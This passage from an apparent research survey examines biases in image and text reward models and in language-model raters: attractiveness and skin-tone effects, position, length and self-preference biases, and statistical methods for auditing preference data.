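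Xu then applied the same shift to everything except the skin. The penalty was about the same size, at 0.81 times the skin penalty for the LAION predictor and 1.22 times for PickScore, and both confidence intervals included 1. This is good evidence that an edit can lower a score without the scorer responding to the feature the edit was meant to change.

"Fidelity preference" describes the LAION predictor better than PickScore. The LAION predictor penalised blur about six times as heavily as a change in skin lightness, while PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals. If making a face more attractive also smooths its skin, part of PickScore's 0.64 correlation with attractiveness could come from rewarding softness, though nobody has tested this.

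Body width is a clearer example of how an edit can mislead. Xu stretched or narrowed the torsos of 54 generated people, and three of the four scorers gave lower scores after both changes. Scores fell as distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) and had almost no correlation with measured width (0.004). However, the width measure barely responded to the edits, so the second correlation is little evidence about the effect of width. The strongest narrowing also distorted the picture more than the strongest widening, yet scores fell by similar amounts, so the extra distortion could be hiding a mild preference for slimmer bodies. There is a hint of this preference in PickScore, the only scorer for which width had a statistically significant effect after Xu adjusted for distortion.

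Generated faces can also mislead. The LAION predictor clearly favoured darker skin on Xu's generated faces, but on real faces it favoured lighter skin, and the preference was 6.5 times smaller. Xu attributes the first result to the way the generator renders different skin tones. But each comparison was between versions of the same picture, so differences between pictures can't fully explain it. Darkening may have improved the generated faces because they were too bright.

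### Where the audits really conflict

A scorer can favour one person over another and also penalise edits to both. Suppose a photograph of person A scores 6.0 and one of person B scores 5.5, and any change to the skin lowers either score by 0.1. In a test like Xu's, both originals would score higher than their edited versions, with no preference for lighter or darker skin. In a comparison of whole pictures, A would score half a point higher than B. Xu recognises this and writes that the audit neither confirms nor refutes the findings on race, since skin lightness is only one of many features that people associate with race.

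The scorers also differ. On real faces, Xu found a clear fidelity pattern for the LAION predictor and PickScore, but not for HPSv2 and ImageReward, which showed the strongest racial effects in Abdel Magid and colleagues' audit. When Xu simulated choosing the best of four real faces, HPSv2 shifted the selection slightly towards lighter skin, though on generated faces it shifted the selection towards darker skin. The title of Xu's paper therefore claims more than its results support for HPSv2 and ImageReward.

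The audits conflict over how far to trust generated images. Abdel Magid and colleagues used matched synthetic pictures, but Xu shows that results from synthetic faces can shrink or reverse on real ones. This is a reason to repeat the tests behind the racial rankings with real photographs, but it doesn't show that the rankings would disappear.

An audit of the LAION predictor suggests that a single scorer can have both kinds of bias. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used it to score 81,444 artworks, most of them by Western artists. At a threshold of 6.5, which researchers often use to select high-quality images, 634 of 10,733 realist works passed, compared with 12 of 2,235 cubist works and none of 4,968 abstract paintings. This is consistent with a scorer trained mainly on photographs. But among web images, at the same threshold, those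 with captions mentioning women were more likely than average to pass, and those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The images differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that gender itself caused the difference.

### What the raters' instructions may contribute

Scorers may reward looks because developers asked raters about appeal. PickScore's users chose the image they preferred. HPSv2's contractors ranked images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and their guidelines put image quality ahead of prompt match when the two conflicted. ImageReward's raters had to score prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images. ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness among the five scorers that Mannering and colleagues class as preference models.

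That comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because ImageReward also differed in its raters, prompts and starting model. The user study is a better test, since it assigned the two instructions to participants who judged the same pool of faces. The link with attractiveness was stronger under the aesthetic wording (one-sided p = 0.028; a two-sided test would give about 0.056). The practical effect also looks small. In the simulated contest where the generated faces were much more attractive, they won about 68% of comparisons under the aesthetic wording and 66% under the fidelity wording.

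More precise criteria might help more than changing one phrase. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes raters who judge prompt match and aesthetic quality separately, choosing the best and worst of six images on each. The instructions define aesthetic quality through realism, correct structure and perceptual fidelity, and list over-smoothed skin as a fault. Such criteria could discourage raters from rewarding a retouched look, but they may suit photographs better than deliberately unrealistic art. Wording that reduces the reward for attractiveness would not necessarily reduce racial effects, since optimising for ImageReward turned most non-White people in the images White.

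### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would vary the person and the picture's quality independently. Researchers could start with studio portraits of several hundred people, taken in the same pose and light, with race and gender recorded as the people themselves report them. One panel would rate attractiveness and never see the ranking task. The researchers would then add flaws of known strength, such as a misshapen iris or compression marks, to copies of every portrait. The explanations predict different scores:

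| Comparison | Only fidelity matters | Only looks matter | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flawless portraits, one of a more attractive person | Equal | Attractive person higher | Attractive person higher |
| One person, with and without a flaw | Flawless higher | Equal | Flawless higher |
| Attractive person with a flaw, less attractive person without | Flawless higher | Attractive person higher | Depends on the size of the flaw |

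The last comparison would also show how large a flaw must be to cancel the advantage of an attractive face. Portraits of people from different racial groups, matched for attractiveness, would provide the same test for race. If the researchers also edited faces, they should run both versions in a pair through the editing model, for the same reason that the text experiments compared two rewritten answers.

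Other raters would judge the same portraits, half choosing by fidelity and half by appeal. Training separate scorers on each set of choices, starting from the same version of CLIP, would show how much the instructions matter. If a scorer favored attractive faces more than its raters did, training must have added the difference.

Finally, the researchers would use each scorer to optimise pictures from ordinary starting noise. As a control, they would change the noise by the same amount using a reward that depends only on fine detail, like Abdel Magid and colleagues' neutral reward. The likely cause would be the generator if the people pictured turned White equally often under the scorers and the control, and the scores if this happened mainly under scorers that had also ranked White people's portraits higher.

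## Can language models stand in for human raters on questions of taste?

An experiment like the one with portraits needs thousands of human judgements. Developers often use a language model as the rater instead, to label preference pairs for training and to compare finished models. For questions of taste, this works only if the rater's choices match those of the target population.

### The appeal and the main objection

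Model raters cost much less than human raters. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons for five language models released in 2026. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, assume that a person takes two to three minutes to rate an answer and earns $25 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 ratings would cost about $830 to $1,250.

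The 2026 models are also consistent. When Lukassen and colleagues sent them the same comparisons twice, they repeated 91–98% of their verdicts. In the small test described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, though the task was different.

A model rater's consistency becomes a problem when people's tastes differ. If 70% of readers prefer poem A to poem B, a reward model should score A about 0.85 higher. If the reward model is trained on the choices of a model rater that picks A 98 times in 100, the gap grows to 3.9. Poem A still scores higher, as it should, but by as much as if almost all readers preferred it. Asking the model rater again doesn't help. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which repeats its judgements of creative writing seven times, notes that repetition averages out random variation but not real disagreement about quality.

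The main objection is that language models have biases of their own, many of which are shared across models. A popular model's bias also affects more ratings than one person's would, because it reaches every dataset and leaderboard that relies on the model. Combining several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time. If all five are wrong about the same pairs, the majority verdict is right only 70% of the time.

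Lukassen and colleagues found signs of such overlap among language models. They rewrote answers in an emotional tone and checked which verdicts changed. Differences between the rewrites explained 90% of the variation, so some rewrites changed nearly every model's verdict and others almost none. They had no human judgements of the rewrites, so they can't tell whether the models shared a bias or all correctly rated some rewrites as worse.

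### Tests against human choices

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test taste separately from correctness. Twenty language models responded to writing requests in eight genres, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. Eleven trained raters then scored responses from 0 (unusable) to 3 (publishable). A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three raters preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths did not differ too much. This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

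Standard reward models, which give each response a single number, picked the human raters' favourite 52.7% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Fourteen language models from 2025, used as raters, averaged 53.9%. Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, did better. The three tested averaged about 65% across both languages, with a lowest score of 50.3%. The paper's headline figure of 81.8% is one model's score in English.

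The average also hides variation among the standard reward models. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, which is well above chance for 1,200 pairs and as good as one of the generative models. Two others have identical English scores in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one out would raise the average only to 53.5%.

*Beyond Correctness* stresses how much accuracy varies between genres. For example, the standard reward model AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But these percentages are consistent with 2 correct choices out of 11 and 8 out of 13, and gaps of this size between the best and worst of eight genres are unsurprising when some genres have so few examples.

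The model raters' results on English scripts are harder to attribute to chance. Thirteen of the 14 models disagreed with the human label more often than they agreed, while none did so on English poems. The models may share a taste in scripts that differs from the human raters'. However, there appear to be only about 23 script pairs, and the benchmark had four English raters, so the human raters' taste could be the unusual one.

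The pairs are only loosely matched for length. Among the English pairs, the preferred responses vary in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, which could not happen if the responses in each pair were nearly the same length.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories written by people in answer to the same prompt on a Reddit forum, and counts the one with clearly more upvotes as the winner. The winner also had to be posted later than the other story, so that it had not won just by being visible for longer. Longer stories won 65% of the resulting pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The final test has 2,480 pairs.

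Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs of stories from the same forum chose the winning story up to 78% of the time. The best untrained model rater, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73% of the time, and small open models 56–60%. Selecting the training pairs carefully mattered more than having many of them. A small reward model trained on about a million pairs without the length correction levelled off at 70% and usually picked the longer story.

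The trained models had an advantage over the reward models on WritingPreferenceBench because they had learned from the community whose taste they had to predict. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or surprising humour. A reward model can learn that this forum likes twists, but that preference may not hold for other readers, since experts and general readers can prefer opposite texts.

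Results on the two benchmarks conflict on whether written reasoning helps. On LitBench, it lowered the accuracy of generative reward models from 78% to 72%. On WritingPreferenceBench, reasoning reward models did best, but model raters with extended reasoning did no better than those without it. The reasoning reward models also had different training from the standard ones, so their advantage may not come from reasoning.

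In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) selected 10,794 Chatbot Arena votes on everyday creative or practical prompts that did not require technical accuracy. Seven reward models correctly predicted 60.0–68.7% of held-out votes. The same models scored 59.0–84.1% on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness, so models that were much better at spotting errors were only slightly better at predicting taste. Two other people reviewed 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in about 92% of them.

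### Why accuracy has a ceiling

A score of 68.7% is better than it sounds, because people disagree and so nobody could score 100% on this test. Suppose 70% of people choose the majority's answer on every pair, and each label is one randomly chosen person's vote. A model that always picks the majority's answer will match the label 70% of the time, and no model that sees only the request and the two answers can do better.

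Two randomly chosen people would agree even less often, 58% of the time. Both pick the majority's answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both pick the other with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having any special insight into quality.

In general, the ceiling is the average size of the majority. The same ceiling can come from very different patterns of disagreement:

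| How people split | Highest possible accuracy against one person's vote | How often two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 70:30 on every pair | 70% | 58% |
| 50:50 on half the pairs, 90:10 on the rest | 70% | 66% |
| 50:50 on 60% of pairs, unanimous on the rest | 70% | 70% |

Jia and colleagues connect the scores below 70% with earlier findings that raters agree 70–80% of the time. But that agreement would not limit scores to 70%, because the ceiling on a model's score is at least as high as the rate at which two people agree, and usually higher. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, 70% agreement would put the ceiling at about 82%, and 80% agreement would put it at about 89%. The reward models would then have considerable room to improve.

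If opinion on every pair really split 70:30, the best reward model would have almost no room left. A model that picks the majority's answer on a share q of the pairs has an accuracy of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

An accuracy of 60% then means the model chose the majority's answer on 75% of pairs, and 68.7% means it did so on 97%. The data have only one vote per pair, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

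Collecting more votes per pair raises the ceiling on accuracy. If people split 70:30, a single random rater matches the population's majority 70% of the time, and the majority of three matches it 78% of the time. In WritingPreferenceBench, at least two of three trained raters had to agree on each label, and the pairs also needed a clear score gap. The ceiling therefore can't explain why standard reward models scored only 52.7% on this benchmark.

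Specifying whose taste to apply also removes much of the disagreement. For each pair of answers, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write two sets of criteria, one favouring each answer. GPT-4.1 picked the user's choice about 95% of the time when given the criteria that favoured it, and the rejected answer 88–89% of the time when given the criteria that favoured that one. The task was fairly easy, because GPT-4o had seen both answers when it wrote the criteria. But the result suggests that a model rater can follow a stated taste, though it leans somewhat towards the answer people chose.

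### Position

A model rater has a position bias if it favours an answer because it appears first or second. The clean test is to show each pair in both orders. Some verdicts would change even if the order stayed the same, so Lukassen and colleagues calculate

position effect = share of verdicts that change after a swap − share that change after a plain repeat.

On 439 pairs, the effect was at most 6 percentage points for the 2026 language models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was larger for two older models, at 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 points for GPT-4o.

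Position bias persists in typed decision models, which are newer and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They are about 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models, but all eight that the researchers tested had the bias, by up to 24 points. In most of the bias tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. Position could therefore matter more for taste than these results suggest, because a choice between two good poems is more likely to be close.

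Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes any fixed advantage for one position. A rater that always picks the first answer will produce a tie, because averaging can't create a preference where there is none.

### Length and tone

To test for length bias, researchers add words to an answer without adding content. If they pad only the worse answer, a model biased against padding will look reliable. Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer in some prompts and the better one in others, using maths and science questions. All five 2026 models too often switched to the worse answer when the better one was padded, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers.

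Results for older models suggest the opposite bias, a preference for longer answers. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model trimmed the better answer and lengthened the worse one. The researchers counted only verdicts that had been right before the change, to exclude ordinary mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 66% of these verdicts, o4-mini 31% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11%. A correction designed for models that favour long answers could therefore increase bias in models that penalise padding.

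Neither study had people judge the edited answers, so the results don't show whether readers would also rate padded answers lower, as the newer models did. Stories are also harder to lengthen without adding content. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that model raters differ in how they respond to length, and warns that a single accuracy score can hide such differences.

Tone may matter more for creative work because it is part of what readers judge in a story. A model rater that reacts to tone differently from readers will reward the wrong stories. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful swayed the 2026 models as easily as the older ones. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect. In an earlier experiment, model raters also chose flattering answers more often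 than people did.

### Favouring its own text or recognising better text

If a model rater picks its own story over a rival's, it may favour its own writing, or its story may be better. Researchers can't tell which from its win rate alone, so they need other raters' verdicts on the same pairs. Suppose model A's stories beat model B's in 65% of A's own verdicts, 62% of other models' verdicts and 50% of readers' verdicts. Of the 15-point gap between A and readers, 3 points are particular to A. The other 12 reflect a taste that the models share but readers don't, so replacing A with another model as the rater would not remove them.

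*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three language models to rate feedback written by smaller models from their own families and from others. A Gemma model favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points more than the other raters did, and a Llama model by 2.6 points more. A Qwen model favoured its own family by 2.8 points less.

Yang and colleagues tried to hold quality constant. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale as equally good. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The measure of self-preference was

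share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times − the same share for a designated answer when both came from other models.

The results ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which clearly favoured other models' answers. Eight models tended to favour their own answers, nine tended to favour those of other models, and three showed almost no preference.

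The subtraction doesn't remove general tastes in length and style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either of two outside answers can be the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs in which the model made the same choice in both orders. This corrects for how decisive a model is. A model that writes and prefers long answers will still appear to favour itself, even if it likes a rival's long answers just as much.

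A newer experiment, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), prevented models from favouring their own phrasing by having them all choose from the same stock of sentences. Ten models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from 200 ready-made ones. They then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

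At first, several models seemed to favour their own work. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than others', and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher. But nearly all the other models also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that allows for each rater's severity and the quality of each model's selections:

score = rater's severity + selecting model's quality + quality of the individual selection + self-preference.

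Average self-preference was 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero, after two raters that gave almost everything the same scores were excluded. But self-preference varied substantially in a further analysis that let it differ between raters, so some models may favour their own work while others undervalue it.

In a second round, the researchers labelled each selection as either the rater's "own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. Selections labelled as the rater's own scored 0.43 points higher on average. A developer can avoid this effect by hiding who wrote each text, which is especially important when a model revises its own drafts.

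Hiding who wrote a text doesn't remove a model rater's general preference for AI writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model rater gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality, among other qualities, without being told which stories AI had written. Its scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 qualities tested. The paper calls this self-preference, but it could equally be a preference for AI prose in general. The writing a model prefers also need not resemble the writing it produces. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training, the stage that includes preference training, made models' stories more predictable but barely changed how much the models favoured predictable stories as raters.

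### Preferences in open-ended brainstorming

Models show preferences even when the choice is almost arbitrary. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (October 2026), Blumer, Kumar and colleagues asked five smaller models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two invented city names. For each category, they presented 200 pairs in both orders, with 50 versions of the question, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per model.

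The five models came from four developers but had many leanings in common. All five preferred larger numbers (which won 70–79% of the time) and names that were more popular among babies born in 2020 (65–75%). Most also favoured names that begin with a vowel. There was no human comparison group, so these leanings may not be biases. Many parents presumably like currently popular names too.

The form of the question is a more obvious problem. All 50 versions were meant to ask for the same preference, but the results varied between them by more than chance would explain. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say which name it would "put first", it usually picked the one that came first in the alphabet. Order also mattered, most of all for Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the first of two baby names 82% of the time, compared with 51–57% for the other four models. Position effects may therefore be larger than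 in Lukassen and colleagues' test when no option is clearly better, though that test used newer models.

Leanings also carried over from making a list to choosing from it. When Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 200 city names, it worked through one theme at a time, such as the seasons. When choosing from the list, it favoured some themes, such as mythology, over others, such as medieval trades, under almost every version of the question. If a developer uses the same model to write and rate candidate answers, the model's leanings can affect both stages.

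### Uses that the evidence supports

The three tests of taste measured the accuracy of models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models predict people's preferences. In the 2026 results, leading language models had almost no position bias on ordinary comparisons. But a model can be unaffected by the order of two poems and still pick the one that most readers like less.

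The evidence best supports using a model rater to apply a criterion that people have chosen, such as "prefer the shorter and plainer reply". It also supports training a reward model on the target population's choices, as LitBench did with its forum. In both cases, the model applies people's preferences to more text than they could read.

Model raters can reasonably compare whole systems if human judgements guide them. *LitReview Arena* (2026) ranked AI systems that write literature reviews and compared model raters' rankings with experts'. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.37 to 0.77, depending on the criterion. Giving it relevant examples of expert judgements raised the correlations to between 0.83 and 0.95. Literature reviews are less a matter of taste than poems are, so the gain may be smaller for creative work.

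The evidence does not support using an untrained model rater as the only source of preference pairs for stories, jokes or poems, or as a measure of how divided the public is. A developer who wants to use one should first compare its choices with those of people from the target population, separately for each genre. The margin of error on the model's accuracy is about 5 percentage points with 400 pairs in a genre, but about 30 with 11 pairs, the number WritingPreferenceBench apparently had for Chinese poetry.

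## How an audit can locate a bias, and what a correction can do

Suppose a developer trains a model to write short stories and notices that its prose is becoming more ornate. The reward model seems to give higher scores to stories with more adjectives and metaphors. The cause could be the prompts, the candidate stories, the raters, the rating task, the scoring or the training of the reward model. An audit can separate these causes by changing one at a time and keeping the rest the same. The figures in this example are invented.

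### Stating the target

The developer first writes down what the reward should represent. Here, it should represent which of two stories adults who read fiction for pleasure would rather read, averaged over customers' story requests. The developer also needs a measure of ornament, such as the number of adjectives and figures of speech per 100 words, to identify the more ornate story in each pair.

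In the existing preference data, raters chose the more ornate story in 58% of pairs, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.32. Whether this preference is a bias depends on how often the target readers would choose the more ornate story.

### Changing one thing at a time

Reweighting the prompts comes first because it needs no new ratings. Suppose 60% of the dataset's prompts ask for fantasy and 40% for realistic fiction, and the ornate story wins 66% of the fantasy pairs and 46% of the realistic ones, or 58% overall. If only 25% of customers' requests are for fantasy, the reweighted figure is 0.25 × 66 + 0.75 × 46 = 51%. A drop this large suggests that the prompt mix is a source of the bias. But reweighting can't represent a genre that the dataset lacks, and it reduces precision. With these weights, 10,000 pairs provide as much information as about 6,600 pairs collected in the right proportions.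 The reward model may also have learned to treat the two genres differently, so the developer should check its scores within each genre before attributing the bias to the mix.

To test whether the candidates are the source of the bias, the developer keeps the same prompts, raters and form, but asks the model for stories in different styles. For example, most of the plain stories in the original data may have come from a weaker model. If ornate stories stop winning once the plain ones are equally well made, the candidates were the source. The test could mislead if asking for plain prose also changes the plot or the length, and it can't reveal demand for a style that nobody thought to request.

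Next, a second panel, recruited from the target readers, judges the original pairs with the original instructions. Suppose it chooses the ornate story in 50% of fantasy pairs and 46% of realistic ones, or 48.4% overall. The drop from 58% suggests that the first panel's taste raised the original figure, although the two panels might also have understood the question differently. The comparison would not reveal a preference that both panels share, such as one for familiar phrasing.

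Reweighting the prompts alone lowers the figure by 7 points, and changing the raters alone lowers it by 9.6. Doing both lowers it by only 11 points, to 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 46 = 47%. The effects overlap because both changes remove the first panel's liking for ornate fantasy. A developer who tested only the prompts or only the raters would attribute most of the problem to whichever they tested, so a few combined tests are worth running.

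Repeating items, one of the consistency checks described earlier, shows how stable raters' choices are, but not why they lean toward one side. A rater who picks the ornate story once and the plain one the next time gives each side one vote, so the whole leaning comes from raters who repeat their choice, some of whom may have used the same shortcut twice. A developer can learn more by offering a "no preference" option. If 40% of raters take it and the others split evenly, the original leaning came from raters who had no preference but had to choose. However, some raters may use the option to avoid a hard decision.

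An audit can test whether the scoring method contributes to a bias by changing the rating format. The same raters could score each story separately for how much they enjoyed it. If ornate stories win most pairwise choices but have lower average scores, many readers probably prefer them slightly while a few dislike them strongly. Differences in how people use the scale could also produce this result. Some raters would change their answers even if they repeated the pairwise task, so another group should repeat it as a control.

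The last comparison tests people and the reward model on counterfactual pairs, each made up of a plainer and a more ornate version of the same story. Suppose the original raters choose the ornate version 55% of the time and the reward model chooses it 80% of the time. As noted earlier, a higher rate alone doesn't prove exaggeration, so the gap between the two versions' scores is more informative. A 55% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.20, so an average gap of 0.60 would suggest that training had added to the raters' leaning. As with OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without goblins, a high score for ornament doesn't by itself show where the preference came from.

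He and colleagues use a similar rule, correcting a suspected scoring habit only if it passes their two-way rewriting test and the reward model's scores contradict a clear human preference. They look for habits in 50 preference pairs per reward model, which is enough to find common ones. A habit that affects one pair in 20 would be missing from about 8% of such samples.

### The records an audit needs

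Most of these tests are impossible if the developer kept only the two stories and the winner.

| Record | Why the audit needs it |
|---|---|
| Rater identifier | To measure individual leanings and allow for people who rate many pairs |
| Overlapping items, judged by several raters | To separate differences between raters from differences between stories |
| Prompt origin | To reweight the data to match customers' requests |
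| Source of each candidate | To check whether ornate and plain stories came from equally good models |
| Display order | To separate a liking for ornament from a habit of picking the first story |
| Exact question and options, including ties | To compare formats and detect forced choices |

Display order can account for the entire result. If raters have no preference for ornate stories but pick the first story 60% of the time, and the software shows the ornate story first in 90% of pairs, they will choose the ornate story in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of pairs.

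### Why small biases escape small audits

Juzek and Ward's 52.4% preference for chatbot-style words shows how many ratings an audit may need. An audit with 80% power would detect a true leaning of that size four times in five. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the number of independent ratings is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²,

where p is the true share. With p = 0.524, n is about 3,400. The table also shows how much ideal training at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the favoured version, using the formula from the first section.

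| True share choosing the ornate version | Independent ratings needed | Odds after training multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 3,300 |
| 55% | 780 | 55 |
| 52.4% | 3,400 | 6.8 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 2.2 |

A 1-point leaning could therefore more than double the odds of ornate prose, yet an audit of 1,000 ratings would almost certainly miss it. Comparing two panels takes even more data. Distinguishing a panel at 52.4% from one at 50% requires about 6,800 ratings from each.

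These numbers hold only if each rating comes from a different person judging a different pair. Juzek and Ward's 4,039 ratings came from far fewer people and only 30 pairs, so they carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The experiment had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true share of 52.4%. Reaching 80% power the same way would take roughly 14,000 ratings, from more people and on more pairs.

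Adding raters can't make up for having too few pairs. Suppose the preference for ornament varies from one pair of stories to another with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 50 pairs, the average has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however many people judge each pair. Detecting a 2.4-point leaning requires a standard error of about 0.86 points, which takes at least 136 pairs.

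*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows how much it can matter that the same raters label many items. For DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis followed each rater's behaviour across items. For a toxicity dataset, the number rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters worked on separate batches.

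A null result from a small audit is weak evidence that no bias exists. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) recommends using a small pilot to judge whether the likely effect is large enough to detect, and reporting the win rate together with the smallest difference the study could have detected.

### Finding a story pair that divides similar readers

Two panels may differ on a story pair because they have different tastes in general or because of something particular to that pair. Educational testers have a similar problem when one group of students does worse than another on a question. The lower-scoring group may know less about the subject, or the question may be unfair to them.

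Their standard tool is differential item functioning (DIF). Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, explains how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation, uses it. Testers match people from the two groups with similar total scores, then check whether the matched people still perform differently on one question. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from impact, which is the overall difference in performance between groups. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the idea to a 1979 definition, under which a question is unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, regardless of group.

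Preferences have no correct answers, so an audit of stories would match readers on taste. Each reader's taste score could be the number of other pairs in which they chose the more ornate story. In the invented example below, group 1 has 80 readers who usually choose plain stories and 20 who usually choose ornate ones, and group 2 has the reverse.

| Readers choosing the ornate story | Group 1 | Group 2 |
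|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, readers who usually choose plain | 30% | 30% |
| Pair 1, readers who usually choose ornate | 70% | 70% |
| Pair 1, everyone | 38% | 62% |
| Pair 2, readers who usually choose plain | 30% | 50% |
| Pair 2, readers who usually choose ornate | 70% | 85% |
| Pair 2, everyone | 38% | 78% |

The groups differ by 24 points on pair 1, but readers with the same general taste make the same choices in both groups. That isn't true of pair 2, where the ornate story may have a setting that group 2 knows well. If so, the pair is a poor test of whether readers like ornate prose.

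The Mantel–Haenszel method, which ETS uses, combines the matched comparisons into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n).

At each level of taste, a and b are the numbers of group 2 readers who chose the ornate and the plain story, c and d are the corresponding numbers for group 1, and n is the total. The odds ratio is 1 for pair 1 and about 2.4 for pair 2. ETS's most serious category starts at an odds ratio of about 1.9, but it also requires more statistical certainty than 200 readers could provide here. An audit that tests 40 pairs at the 5% level should also produce about two false alarms.

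The result still needs interpretation. Zieky writes that no statistic can determine whether a question is biased, and gives the example of a question on breast cancer in a licensing test for nurses. Women may find it easier than men with the same total score do, but it is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer. The same question could be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

Matching people on the test's own score is also circular, because the score may be biased too. ETS reduces this problem by removing suspicious questions from the score and matching people again. That doesn't help if the bias affects every question equally. If everyone in group 2 took "better" to mean "more elaborate", the misunderstanding would raise their scores on all the pairs and would be counted as their taste in the matching.

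Testers can apply related methods to model raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) examines whether language models' threshold for calling a comment hateful depends on the group it targets. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 showed the largest shifts. An audit that measured only a model's average strictness would miss these differences.

### Opposite biases can cancel out

An overall figure near 50% can be just as misleading for a reward model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and preference-trained language models, and studied five leading reward models closely. One test, StereoSet, has 2,123 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence continues a short text with a stereotype and the other contradicts that stereotype.

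Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, scored the stereotype higher in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% of those about professions, but in only 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion. These opposite leanings nearly cancelled out, so the figure for all pairs was 51%, which looks almost neutral. This pattern was common. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse, while on race they split seven to seven.

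Model raters can produce the same illusion. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), the language model Zephyr labeled 500 tweets. It classed 43.0% as hate speech, exactly the true share, but missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones.

Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. On WinoGender, which compares sentences about people in various jobs that differ only in the pronoun, the reward model ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between "he" and "she". On StereoSet, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models, favouring them in 67% of pairs. The tests measure different things, so a model that favoured "he" for surgeons and "she" for nurses could be balanced overall and still follow stereotypes closely.

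Avoiding stereotypes can also weaken a reward model's preference for coherent text. StereoSet includes irrelevant continuations as well as stereotyped ones. After a sentence about a Hispanic professor, for example, the stereotyped continuation is about illegal immigration and the irrelevant one is about a bruised knee. Four of the five reward models scored the stereotyped but coherent continuation higher in 87–95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, scored the irrelevant one higher in 56%, as did OffsetBias-8B in 69%, a model from the wider group that its developers had trained to resist bias. Among the 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more also tended to favour coherent text less (a correlation of 0.63).

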